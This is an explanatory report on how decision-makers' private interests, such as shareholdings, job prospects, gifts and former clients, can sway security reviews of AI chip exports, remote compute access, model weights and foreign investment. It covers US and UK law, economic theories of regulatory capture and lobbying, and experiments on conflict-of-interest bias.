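# How decision-makers' private interests affect security reviews of AI technology transfers

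## What a security review decides, and what counts as a private interest

A security review is a government's check of whether a sale, an investment or a grant of access would harm national security. Governments have long run such checks on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the most advanced AI chips bound for China, and they now cover several kinds of AI technology transfer. An AI technology transfer is any handover of advanced chips, remote computing power, model weights, model access or know-how to a foreign party. A private interest is something that a decision-maker or their family stands to gain or lose personally. It can come from shares, relatives in business, former clients or the prospect of another job. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could affect an official decision, whether or not it does.

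An American exporter that wants to send Nvidia H200 chips, which train and run AI models, to a cloud company in Shanghai needs an export license, which is government permission to send controlled goods to a named recipient. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse such applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on processing power and memory speed. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and that the buyer will screen its own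 customers so that barred companies cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from the shipment. Officials then decide whether this buyer may receive the chips, and on what terms.

### What can change hands

Chips are the easiest thing to control because someone has to ship them. But a Chinese company can use an H200 without owning one, by renting time over the internet on chips in another country's data center. For years, US licensing depended more on where the hardware went than on who used it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license when the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of compute (processing power) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Online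 shops and social media firms that use the chips to recommend products or posts are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for a large amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Based on Nvidia's published speed for the H200, the threshold is roughly 760 chips.

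Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are harder to control because anyone with a copy can run the model, and no government can recall a copied file. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put the first export control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed the licensing category for weights.

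A foreign party can also buy a stake in the company that makes the technology. A board seat or a controlling share gives it access to the engineers and designs, and a say in who the customers are. In 2017 President Trump blocked a fund backed by Chinese state money from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip designer.

All these controls exist because of what a rival state could do with the computing power. In its November 2026 rule, BIS lists the dangers as more effective weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

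### The export license, step by step

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the export regulations that governs licensing, limits the whole procedure to 90 days. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, return it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Defense looks mainly at military and regional stability concerns, Energy at nuclear ones, and State at a wider list that includes terrorism and crime control. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

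When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair the Commerce Secretary appoints. The chair hears from the departments, and from the applicant if it wants to appear in person, then decides alone within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries who decide by majority vote. From there a case can go to the Export Administration Review Board, a group of cabinet secretaries chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the president. The time limits for these steps total 90 days.

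In practice the review clock often stops, for instance when the applicant agrees to a delay or when US officials abroad check that the buyer is real. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, the export lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) write that waiting times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years, and they describe an exodus of senior career staff. Auditors had found weaknesses in BIS licensing well before then.

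Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in a Senate-confirmed post, can appeal a case to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal it further. An analyst at the Defense Department who thinks a chip sale is dangerous therefore depends on political appointees to appeal. If they don't do so within the five days, the decision stands. Outsiders will rarely learn that anyone objected, because federal law keeps license applications confidential.

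Appointees can also step in before any dispute. In February 2025 the acting head of BIS asked to review licenses "to ensure policy alignment", according to a message from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, that Export Compliance Daily (2025) saw. Licensing officers then put some applications on hold, though the association added that its sources said BIS had imposed no formal hold. In March, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that a former senior official had written to every member of the Senate committee that oversees BIS, arguing that the review could violate the licensing procedures in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

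Instead of deciding case by case, BIS can rewrite the regulations for all applicants at once, and the 2018 act lets it do so without prior notice or public comment. The H200 rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS expected it to bring in about 100 more applications a year. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, and BIS then issued the rule to implement his policy. The remote-access rule also came from outside BIS, which announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's own security staff (BIS, 2026).

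Governments can loosen general rules as well as tighten them. BIS (2026), for example, eased controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Governments can also use the rules as leverage in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the rule about a month later, after trade talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Timura and Toussaint call this use of export rules a departure from past practice.

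### Arms sales and the role of Congress

Weapons go through a different review, which the State Department runs under the Arms Export Control Act. For large sales the president must notify Congress and then wait 30 days for most buyers, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close allies. By custom, before notifying Congress, the department shows the case to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees, who can hold it up informally. During the waiting period Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which blocks the sale if it becomes law. The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency, as Trump did in May 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Jordan.

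The president can veto a joint resolution, like any bill. From 1974 until the 1980s, Congress could instead block an arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which needed only a majority in each chamber and no signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress could not block executive actions this way, and in 1986 Congress changed the arms sales law to comply. Congress now needs two thirds of both chambers to block a sale the president wants.

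The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counted 274 resolutions of disapproval since 1974 and found that Congress had never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. Congress came close under the older procedure in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 against President Reagan's sale of radar planes to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate allowed it by 52 to 48. A 1985 law led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against the emergency sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

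This check is weak, but it leaves a public record of how members of Congress voted, which is why researchers who study money and export decisions have often studied arms sales. Chip licenses leave no such record. As of March 2026, the BIS licensing procedure required notice to Congress only in narrow cases, such as sensitive exports to the military or police of Iran, North Korea or Syria. Those cases did not include AI chips for China.

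### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other members are Commerce, Defense, State, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security and two offices that report directly to the president. The committee can examine any deal that would give a foreign party control of a US business. Since a 2018 law, it can also examine smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor would get a board seat or nonpublic technical information.

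Most companies file voluntarily, because the government can otherwise unwind a deal years after it closes. Some must file, including many buyers of critical technology firms and some investors backed by a foreign government. The committee has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It has most of its influence through the conditions it negotiates, such as allowing only US citizens to handle certain source code. Only the president can block a deal, and he has 15 days to decide once the committee sends him the case. The statute bars courts from reviewing his findings, though a federal appeals court held in 2014 that companies have a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

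The takeover of US Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel shows how much depends on that last step. The committee could not agree on the deal and passed it to President Biden, who blocked it in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review and approved the same merger that June, with conditions that included a special share giving the government a veto over some company decisions.

### Private interests, and two things that resemble them

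The most obvious private interest is a shareholding. An official who owns Nvidia stock can gain from approving Nvidia's exports. With a family business, the money goes to a spouse, brother or adult child, perhaps through a contract with the foreign buyer that has nothing to do with chips. A past client is a subtler interest, because an official who advised an exporter a year ago may have nothing left to earn from it but may still feel loyal or see the question as the client framed it.

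A future job is even harder to identify, because the official and the firm never have to mention it. An official who hopes to work for a chipmaker has a reason not to annoy chipmakers. This is the main worry about the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the firms those posts regulate or buy from. Gifts range from a dinner to an aircraft. Campaign money helps officials stay in office, though it isn't personal income, and it matters most for presidents and for the members of Congress who vote on arms sales.

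None of these interests is corruption in itself. A quid pro quo is a favorable decision made in exchange for a benefit, and most private interests never lead to one. Capture, in which an agency serves the firms it oversees instead of the public, can happen without any official making money from it.

The 25% cut of H200 sales that Trump announced was to go to the US government, not to any official, so it is separate from officials' private interests. It still gives the government as a whole a reason to approve a sale that a security review might otherwise stop, and no conflict-of-interest law covers it.

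Officials also disagree about policy on the merits. When the H200 rule came out, BIS quoted its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the remote-access rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. People can hold either view without a financial stake. It is therefore very hard to infer motive from a single decision, because an official who approves a sale out of conviction signs the same license as one who approves it because of a shareholding.

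### What US law forbids

The central rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The rule also covers the financial interests of the official's spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organization in which the official holds a position, and of any employer with whom the official is negotiating a job. The penalty is up to one year in prison, or up to five if the violation is willful.

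The criminal conflict-of-interest law leaves out many private interests. An adult child's company does not count unless the official has a stake in it too. Ethics regulations exempt diversified funds and small holdings, such as $15,000 or less of a listed company's stock. The law also applies only to a "particular matter", which has to focus on specific parties or on an identifiable group such as one industry. A single license plainly qualifies, and a rule for makers of advanced chips probably does, but a broad policy on trade with China may not. A separate regulation on impartiality covers close relatives and anyone the official worked for or advised in the previous year. An official can lose their job for breaking it, but doing so is not a crime.

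An official with a conflict can sell the asset, withdraw from the decision (recusal), or get written permission to take part anyway (an ethics waiver). To grant a regular employee a waiver, the official who appointed them must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. The test is looser for outside experts on advisory committees, because the need for their services can outweigh the conflict.

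The president and vice president are exempt from section 208. Justice Department lawyers reached that conclusion in 1974, and Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989. The usual argument is that the Constitution gives the president's powers to one person, so nobody could take over if he had to recuse himself. The president must still publish his financial holdings, and the Constitution forbids him to accept gifts or payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Bribery law applies to him in principle, although the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity limits the evidence that prosecutors could use. Section 208 doesn't cover members of Congress either, so they may vote on an arms sale while owning shares in the manufacturer, as long as they disclose their trades.

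BIS's H200 rule requires the private laboratory that tests the chips to have no financial interest in any party to the transaction, but the president, who decided to allow the sales, faces no such requirement.

*Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, sets out the rules for people who leave office under section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Former officials may never represent a private party before the government on a specific matter they handled themselves. If the matter was only under their responsibility, the ban lasts two years. For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not lobby their old department or represent a foreign government. For the most senior officials, the lobbying ban lasts two years and extends to high officials across the executive branch.

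These limits concern contact with the government, so a former BIS official can usually join a chip company the day after leaving and advise it on license applications, as long as a colleague handles that contact. Whether cooling-off periods change much is disputed. Section 207 also doesn't cover people moving from industry into government. Presidents Clinton, Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden added ethics pledges by executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's on the first day of his second term.

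The Congressional Research Service report also found that 8% of appointees of Presidents George W. Bush and Obama had been registered lobbyists before or after serving. The share was highest at the Commerce Department, which houses BIS, at 18%. These figures leave out appointees who went to work for a company without registering as lobbyists, so the total movement between government and industry must be larger.

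### The United Kingdom

Britain relies more on individual ministers and less on criminal law. The business secretary decides on export licenses with advice from the foreign and defense ministries, and Parliament can question a license but has no vote on it. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a single minister in the Cabinet Office rules on foreign takeovers, and buyers must notify the government of deals in listed sectors, including AI. Companies can challenge the minister's decision in court.

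No British statute corresponds to section 208. The Ministerial Code requires ministers, including the prime minister, to avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest. An independent adviser investigates breaches, but the prime minister decides what action to take, even when the conduct is the prime minister's own.

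## Theories of how a private interest changes a decision

An official who rules on an export license has to weigh the sale's value against the risk of harm. Suppose the sale brings the country a benefit B, and the buyer will misuse the goods with probability p, which would cause the country a loss L. An official who cares only about the public approves the sale when B is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below B/L. The cut-off B/L is the highest risk of misuse worth accepting.

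Suppose the official also gains x personally if the sale goes ahead, and gives that gain a weight of w. If w is 0, the official ignores the gain, and if w is 1, a dollar for the official counts as much as a dollar for the country. The official now approves when B + wx is greater than p × L, so the cut-off rises to (B + wx)/L.

If B is 100 and L is 1,000, for example, the cut-off is 10%. A private gain of 50 with a weight of one half is worth 25 to the official and raises the cut-off to 12.5%. If the risks of different applications range evenly from 0 to 50%, an official without the private interest approves 20% of them and an official with it approves 25%. The official should have refused the extra applications, which all carry risks between 10% and 12.5%.

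The private interest does harm only in marginal cases, since either official would approve a sale with a 2% risk and refuse one with a 40% risk. Each extra approval loses the public 12.5 on average, and together these losses equal about 6% of the value that the sound approvals create. The harm grows with the square of the private gain. Doubling the gain to 50 would raise the loss to 25%, because there would be twice as many bad approvals and each would lose twice as much on average. A gain of 400 would move the cut-off to 50%, and the official with the private interest would then approve even the sale with a 40% risk.

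The effect also depends on how many cases are marginal. If all the risks lay between 5% and 15%, the same gain worth 25 would raise approvals from 50% to 75%. When general rules exempt the safest sales and ban the most dangerous ones, a larger share of the cases left to officials are marginal. An interest can also reduce approvals. An official who owns shares in the exporter's competitor loses from approval, and so refuses some sales that would have been good for the country.

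Even a harmful bias can be hard to detect. To have a good chance of telling a 25% approval rate from a 20% one, a researcher would need about 1,100 decisions by officials with a private interest and as many by officials without one. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under its H200 rule, and at that rate it would take more than 20 years to collect 2,200 decisions.

### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave a general reason why officials so often stand to gain privately from their decisions. He argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A favorable rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms but cost each voter only a few dollars, so it isn't worth a voter's time to learn about the rule, let alone campaign against it. In return for the rule, the firms give the party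 in power votes and resources such as campaign money.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits, especially where their average journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. Across 48 states, he found looser limits where rail journeys were longer, where farmers owned more trucks and where more of the roads had a good surface. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result for roads is also consistent with states setting limits to protect their highways.

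His theory also covers politicians who refuse to do favors. An industry that gets nothing from its representative will work to elect "a more complaisant successor". This is influence by selection, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In the cut-off model, the new official may have no private gain but sincerely believe that the sale is worth 125 instead of 100. The cut-off is then 12.5% again, and conflict-of-interest law can't change it because the official has no shares to sell.

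Stigler also suspected that politicians receive much of their payment through ordinary business. He guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can hire a legislator's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor. A contract with an official's family company could work the same way.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate his article with it. A reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket, fifty years after the article's publication, argues that he overclaimed. Export controls are hard for his theory to explain because they stop firms from selling things they want to sell, and Stigler treated burdensome rules as exceptions. In export control, capture would more likely take the form of loose licensing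 or weak enforcement. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind across regulations and agencies.

Two decades after Stigler, Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* modelled a government in which political leaders oversee an agency that supervises a firm. The agency learns things about the firm that the leaders can't see, and the firm can reward it for keeping quiet. In a security review, an analyst might find that a buyer supplies a foreign army and leave this out of the file in return for a reward. A risk of 30% could then look like 5%, and a minister with no private interest could approve the sale in good faith. Checking only the minister's finances would not reveal the analyst's private interest.

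*The politics of government decision-making* also rejects the idea that the group willing to pay most wins the regulator's favor. In its model, a firm has more influence the more it knows that political leaders don't. The government's best response is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from the agency's decisions. For chip licenses, this could mean smaller quantities per license, or standard terms that leave officials less room to grant favors.

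### The promise of a job

A firm can also reward an official with a well-paid job after they leave office, which Brezis and Weiss (1997) call "an implicit bribe". De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why such a job can work better than an actual bribe. In their model, a firm keeps bringing new products to a government, some of them dangerous. The average risk is low enough that the government approves each product unless its expert reports evidence of danger. An expert who finds such evidence can hide it and hope for a reward.

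No court would enforce a deal to trade leniency for a later job, so the expert has to trust the firm. Each time the firm hires a lenient expert, it builds this trust, because later experts can see that leniency is rewarded, whereas they would never hear of a secret bribe. If anyone asks, the firm can say that it hired the expert for their skill, which leaves investigators with no agreement to find.

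A firm's promise of a later job is credible only if the firm expects to deal with the agency often and cares about later approvals, because otherwise it has no reason to reward anyone afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that a government should usually restrict later jobs only for experts who reported no danger, because a complete ban also stops honest experts from taking their skills to industry.

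Fear of a loss can affect a decision in the same way as hope of a gain. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theories, includes models of coercive pressure. In the cut-off model, an official who would lose 50 by refusing a sale faces the same choice as one who would gain 50 by approving it.

### Paying for a policy

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built the standard model of quid pro quo, for the case of tariffs. Each organized industry offers the government contributions that depend on the trade policy it chooses. The government then picks the policy that suits it best, given both the money and the welfare of voters. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, write the government's goal as

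βW + (1 − β)C

where W is the welfare of the whole population, C is the total of contributions, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. Each lobby wants the highest welfare for its own members after subtracting what it pays. In Goldberg and Maggi's version the government and the lobbies bargain their way to the policy that is best for all of them jointly. The contributions cancel out, because whatever a lobby pays, the government receives. The government therefore acts as if it cared about everyone's welfare with weight β and about lobby members' welfare a second time with weight 1 − β. The tariff t on an industry's product follows from this:

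t/(1 + t) = [(I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α)] × (z/e)

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, α is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. An industry with a lobby gets a higher tariff if its output is large compared with imports, because it then gains more from a higher price. The tariff is lower if imports react strongly to price, because it then does more damage. An industry without a lobby gets a negative tariff, which means the government subsidizes competing imports. If β is 1, or if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the result is free trade.

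For example, if an industry has a lobby, half the country's population belongs to lobbies, the industry's output is five times imports, and e is 1.5, the tariff is 21% when β is 0.9 and 3.5% when β is 0.98.

Goldberg and Maggi estimated β at about 0.98, with a range of 0.97 to 0.99, from American import barriers other than tariffs in 1983. The weight w in the cut-off model corresponds to (1 − β)/β, so this estimate puts it at roughly 0.02, as if the government valued a dollar of campaign money at two cents of public welfare. At that weight, a lobby would have to contribute more than 1,200 to move the cut-off in the first example from 10% to 12.5%. But the estimate concerns campaign money and a whole government, and an official may care much more about a dollar that goes to their own family.

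The estimate also rests on a weak classification of industries as organized or unorganized. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2011) reports that every industry in the American data gives some campaign money, so researchers have had to use ad hoc rules to decide which ones count as organized. The industries they class as unorganized receive protection, which the model rules out.

Small payments don't prove that influence is small. In the cut-off model, a buyer of approval only has to make up for the public loss as the official weighs it. If w is one half, approval costs 20 for a sale with an 11% risk and 600 for one with a 40% risk, so the payment needed is smallest in marginal cases. Still, some apparent returns are implausibly high. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review by Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), describes the US farm law of 2000, which gave agriculture $22 billion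 in subsidies after its lobbies had contributed less than $3.7 million, an implied return of about 600,000%. One explanation is that the lobbies also brought votes. If each of about 4 million farm voters was worth $400 to politicians, the return falls to about $14 per dollar. Another explanation is that the contributions weren't payment for the subsidies.

### Bias and attention

An official can also make the same decisions without knowingly counting any gain. Suppose a shareholding makes an official a little too optimistic, so that every risk looks a fifth smaller than it is. A true risk of 12.5% then looks like 10%, and the official approves every sale with a true risk below 12.5%. An official who deliberately counted a gain worth 25 would approve the same sales, but the optimistic official would truthfully deny having done anything wrong. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people's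 judgment shifts this way.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbying mostly affects how officials spend their time. They note that vote buying doesn't explain well why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, or why groups with no campaign money to offer also get plenty of access. One careful study found that farm groups had bought votes on two farm bills by adding only $180 and $130 to their contributions, so little that legislators were practically giving their votes away. Persuasion doesn't explain the focus on allies well either, because lobbyists trying to persuade should concentrate on the undecided.

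"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes lobbying as a gift of research, political intelligence and labor to friendly legislators. Legislators have too little time for all the causes they support, so free help with one cause leads them to do more for it without changing their opinions.

Officials in security reviews are also short of time. A missed deadline counts as no objection, so an application can go through because nobody had time to examine it. A manager who assigns two analysts to one company's application and none to another's can change the result without overruling anyone.

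### The case for contact with industry

Reiss (2014) objects to the word "capture" because it condemns a close relationship between regulator and industry before anyone has looked at the benefits of that relationship. Industry usually has information that nobody else has, and shares it more readily with a friendly regulator. A chipmaker, for example, knows what its product can do after modification, and often what foreign competitors are offering the same buyer.

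Such information can do more good than the accompanying bias does harm. Suppose B is still 100 and L is still 1,000, and that half of all applications carry a 4% risk and half a 20% risk, but the official can't tell which is which. The average risk is 12%, so an unbiased official refuses them all and the country gains nothing. If exporters supply facts that distinguish the two groups, the official can approve only the lower-risk half, and the country gains 60 on each approval. A friendly official with a cut-off of 12.5% would make the same decisions. But without those facts, the friendly official approves everything and the country loses an average of 20 per application.

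Officials have reason to doubt what a lobbyist tells them, but in the model of Ludema and colleagues they can learn from how much a firm spends. A firm that a policy would hurt only a little sends a letter of protest, while one it would hurt a lot also pays for lobbying. Officials can therefore infer how much is at stake for the firm, even if none of the money reaches them.

This argument is weaker for security reviews than for tariffs. An exporter knows its costs and competitors well but has little reason to find out or disclose whether its customer has military links. Evidence of such links often comes from intelligence agencies. Exporters are therefore likely to be a better source on the benefits of a sale than on its risks.

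Economists have also defended the revolving door. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) argues that regulators who hope for industry jobs build skills that also make them better regulators, and may act more aggressively to show those skills to future employers. Even the prospect of a corrupt deal can make a regulator look harder for violations, because a firm has no reason to make a deal with a regulator who has found nothing. Some of those deals fall through, and the government then gets the evidence. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) shows that regulated firms can perform better when officials may later join them. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that people may accept lower government pay if they expect a good job afterwards.

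A regulator who wants to be valuable to industry can do harm without being lenient. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) describe a "regulatory schooling" view, in which officials may favor complicated rules because firms will later pay for people who understand them. An export control official who plans to become a compliance lawyer could gain much more from a long, confusing regulation than from approving a dangerous sale.

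Bombardini and Trebbi warn readers who want to know whether lobbying is good or bad that they won't find the answer in their review.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What changes | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | The official counts a private gain | Approvals follow payments, and messages without money have no effect |
| Hope of a later job | The official counts a possible salary | Leniency toward firms that apply often and hire former officials |
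| Unconscious bias | The official misjudges the risk | Leniency toward firms in which the official has a stake, even without any deal |
| Selection | A different person holds the post | Approvals change when the official changes, but not when an official sells a stake |
| Attention | Some files get more scrutiny than others | Differences in speed and in questions asked, with opinions unchanged |
| Information | The official knows more | Messages work without money, and approved sales go wrong less often |
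| Expertise | The official works harder or more skillfully | Officials who later join industry are at least as strict as their colleagues |

Some obvious tests of these theories don't work. Foster (2021) argues in *Testing theories of lobbying* that whether firms lobby their friends or their opponents proves little. Awad and Minaudier (2025) add in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* that two policymakers with the same views and powers can attract different sums from lobbyists, depending on what their colleagues want.

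Unpaid messages give a cleaner test of whether companies influence decisions through information or through exchange. If a company's unpaid letter changes a decision, information must matter, because under a pure quid pro quo the letter would have no effect. To study the revolving door between regulators and industry, Lucca and colleagues compare periods of strict and lax enforcement. If officials earn industry jobs by being lenient, fewer of them should leave for industry when enforcement is strict. If they earn those jobs by knowing the rules, more people should both join and leave the agency when enforcement is strict.

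The most direct evidence is what happens after approval. In the first example, 5% of the sales approved by the official without a private interest go wrong, compared with 6.25% of those approved by the official with one. If the private interest instead came with better information about risk, the second figure should be lower than the first. A gap that small takes many cases to detect, and a government may never learn that a buyer passed its chips on. Refusals and delays are also hard to study because, as Bombardini and Trebbi note, successful lobbying to keep things as they are produces no visible change.

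## Experiments on judgment under a conflict of interest

Licensing records rarely show what an official would have decided without a private interest. An experiment can, by having two groups judge the same facts when only their interest differs. Experimenters can also pay participants to be accurate and ask them how biased they think they are, which helps separate deliberate favors from honest mistakes.

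### Taking a client's side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle, such as whether a company should record some revenue now or later, and decided whether the company's treatment complied. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors in the company role approved the accounts 29% of the time, and those in the investor role 21%. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would appear about four times in 100.

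The auditors had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. In the cut-off model, a private interest changes only borderline cases, so the gap across an auditor's ordinary work would probably be smaller than eight points.

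The same researchers then ran an experiment with real money. They put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four: the buyer and the seller of a company, and an adviser for each. All four read the same information. The advisers first helped their clients, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

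The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They apparently believed these figures, since inaccurate valuations lost them money. When asked how much their role had changed their valuations, the sellers' advisers said it had raised them by $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers said it had lowered them by $0.1 million. These estimates imply a gap of about $1 million, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. Advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, and those with accurate valuations were no more likely to bet than the others.

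Some advisers earned a flat fee, some earned more as the price moved in their client's favor, and some could receive up to $10 of future business if the client chose to give it. The last arrangement is closest to an official's hope of a later job. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and the advisers on a flat fee were biased even though they gained nothing by it. In a third experiment with another 112 people, all advisers earned a flat fee, and the private valuations were still $16.5 million and $11.3 million. It made no significant difference whether the advisers never met their clients, sat next to them or chatted with them first.

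Each experiment had only 56 advisers, about nine for each of the six combinations of role and treatment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship. The evidence that taking a side is enough to bias someone is much stronger than the evidence that money doesn't add to the bias.

For a security review, this result makes a former client more worrying than a shareholding of the same value. An official can sell shares, but someone who spent years arguing an exporter's case can't easily read the file impartially again. The result also applies to officials with no private interest. An analyst whose superiors clearly want a sale to go through is in much the same position as the seller's adviser, and conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover this situation.

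*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that help explain where the bias comes from. Participants were randomly assigned to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit, read the same long case file and tried to settle. Each side tended to think a fair outcome was one that favored it, which made pairs less likely to settle. The bias came from selective reading. Pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file settled more often, as did pairs who first listed the weaknesses in their own cases. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania found a similar bias among real negotiators.

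The timing of an interest may matter. An official who owns the exporter's shares before the review begins could misread the evidence from the start. One who gets a job offer after writing an assessment has already read the evidence without that interest, though the offer could still change what the official does next.

### Small gifts

The valuers had to estimate something uncertain, but gifts can sway people even when they know which option is better. Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) studied this with students in Munich in *You Owe Me*. There were 740 students, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017).

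In each round, a student chose between two sellers' products on behalf of a client, played by another student. The products were lotteries, each with two equally likely payoffs to the client. The student earned 20 tokens a round whatever they chose, and the chosen seller earned 16. Before anyone saw the lotteries, one seller received an extra token and could keep it or pass it to the student, who then received two tokens and kept them whichever product they picked. The sellers and the client never learned which product the student had picked, and the groups changed every round. Students therefore gained nothing by returning the favor.

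In Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 working paper, when no gifts were possible, students' choices matched what a client would have chosen in 92% of cases, and students chose the potential giver's product in 34% of rounds. That share rose to 68% when the seller gave the gift and fell to 21% when the seller kept it. In some rounds, the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible client could have wanted it. Students still bought it almost half the time after a gift, but less than 10% of the time when gifts were impossible. They almost never bought it when they were buying for themselves.

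The researchers later doubled the number of decisions in the two main versions of the experiment. The estimated effect of a gift fell from 34 percentage points to 29, according to the online appendix to Malmendier and Schmidt's 2017 article.

Unlike the valuers, these students knew how often their choices had matched the client's wishes. On average they estimated 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. They also thought that other students had done worse. Nearly all agreed that the seller had given the gift to influence them, and many of those who admitted being influenced said they liked the giver more or felt obliged to buy. The cut-off model can't explain this influence, because it only counts gains that depend on the decision.

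When the gift was three times as large, students chose the giver's product half the time instead of 68%, perhaps because a large gift looks more like an attempt to buy them. The 2017 data give only weak evidence of this difference. Still, they don't support rules that allow small gifts on the assumption that only large ones matter. Such rules are common. In 2012, for example, California let local elected officials accept up to $420 a year in gifts from one source. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that gifts should be abolished "for certain domains".

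Sellers who kept their token also lost sales they deserved. When their product was slightly better, students chose it 56% of the time, compared with 92% when gifts were impossible. So an exporter that offers no hospitality where it is customary could be treated worse than its application deserves.

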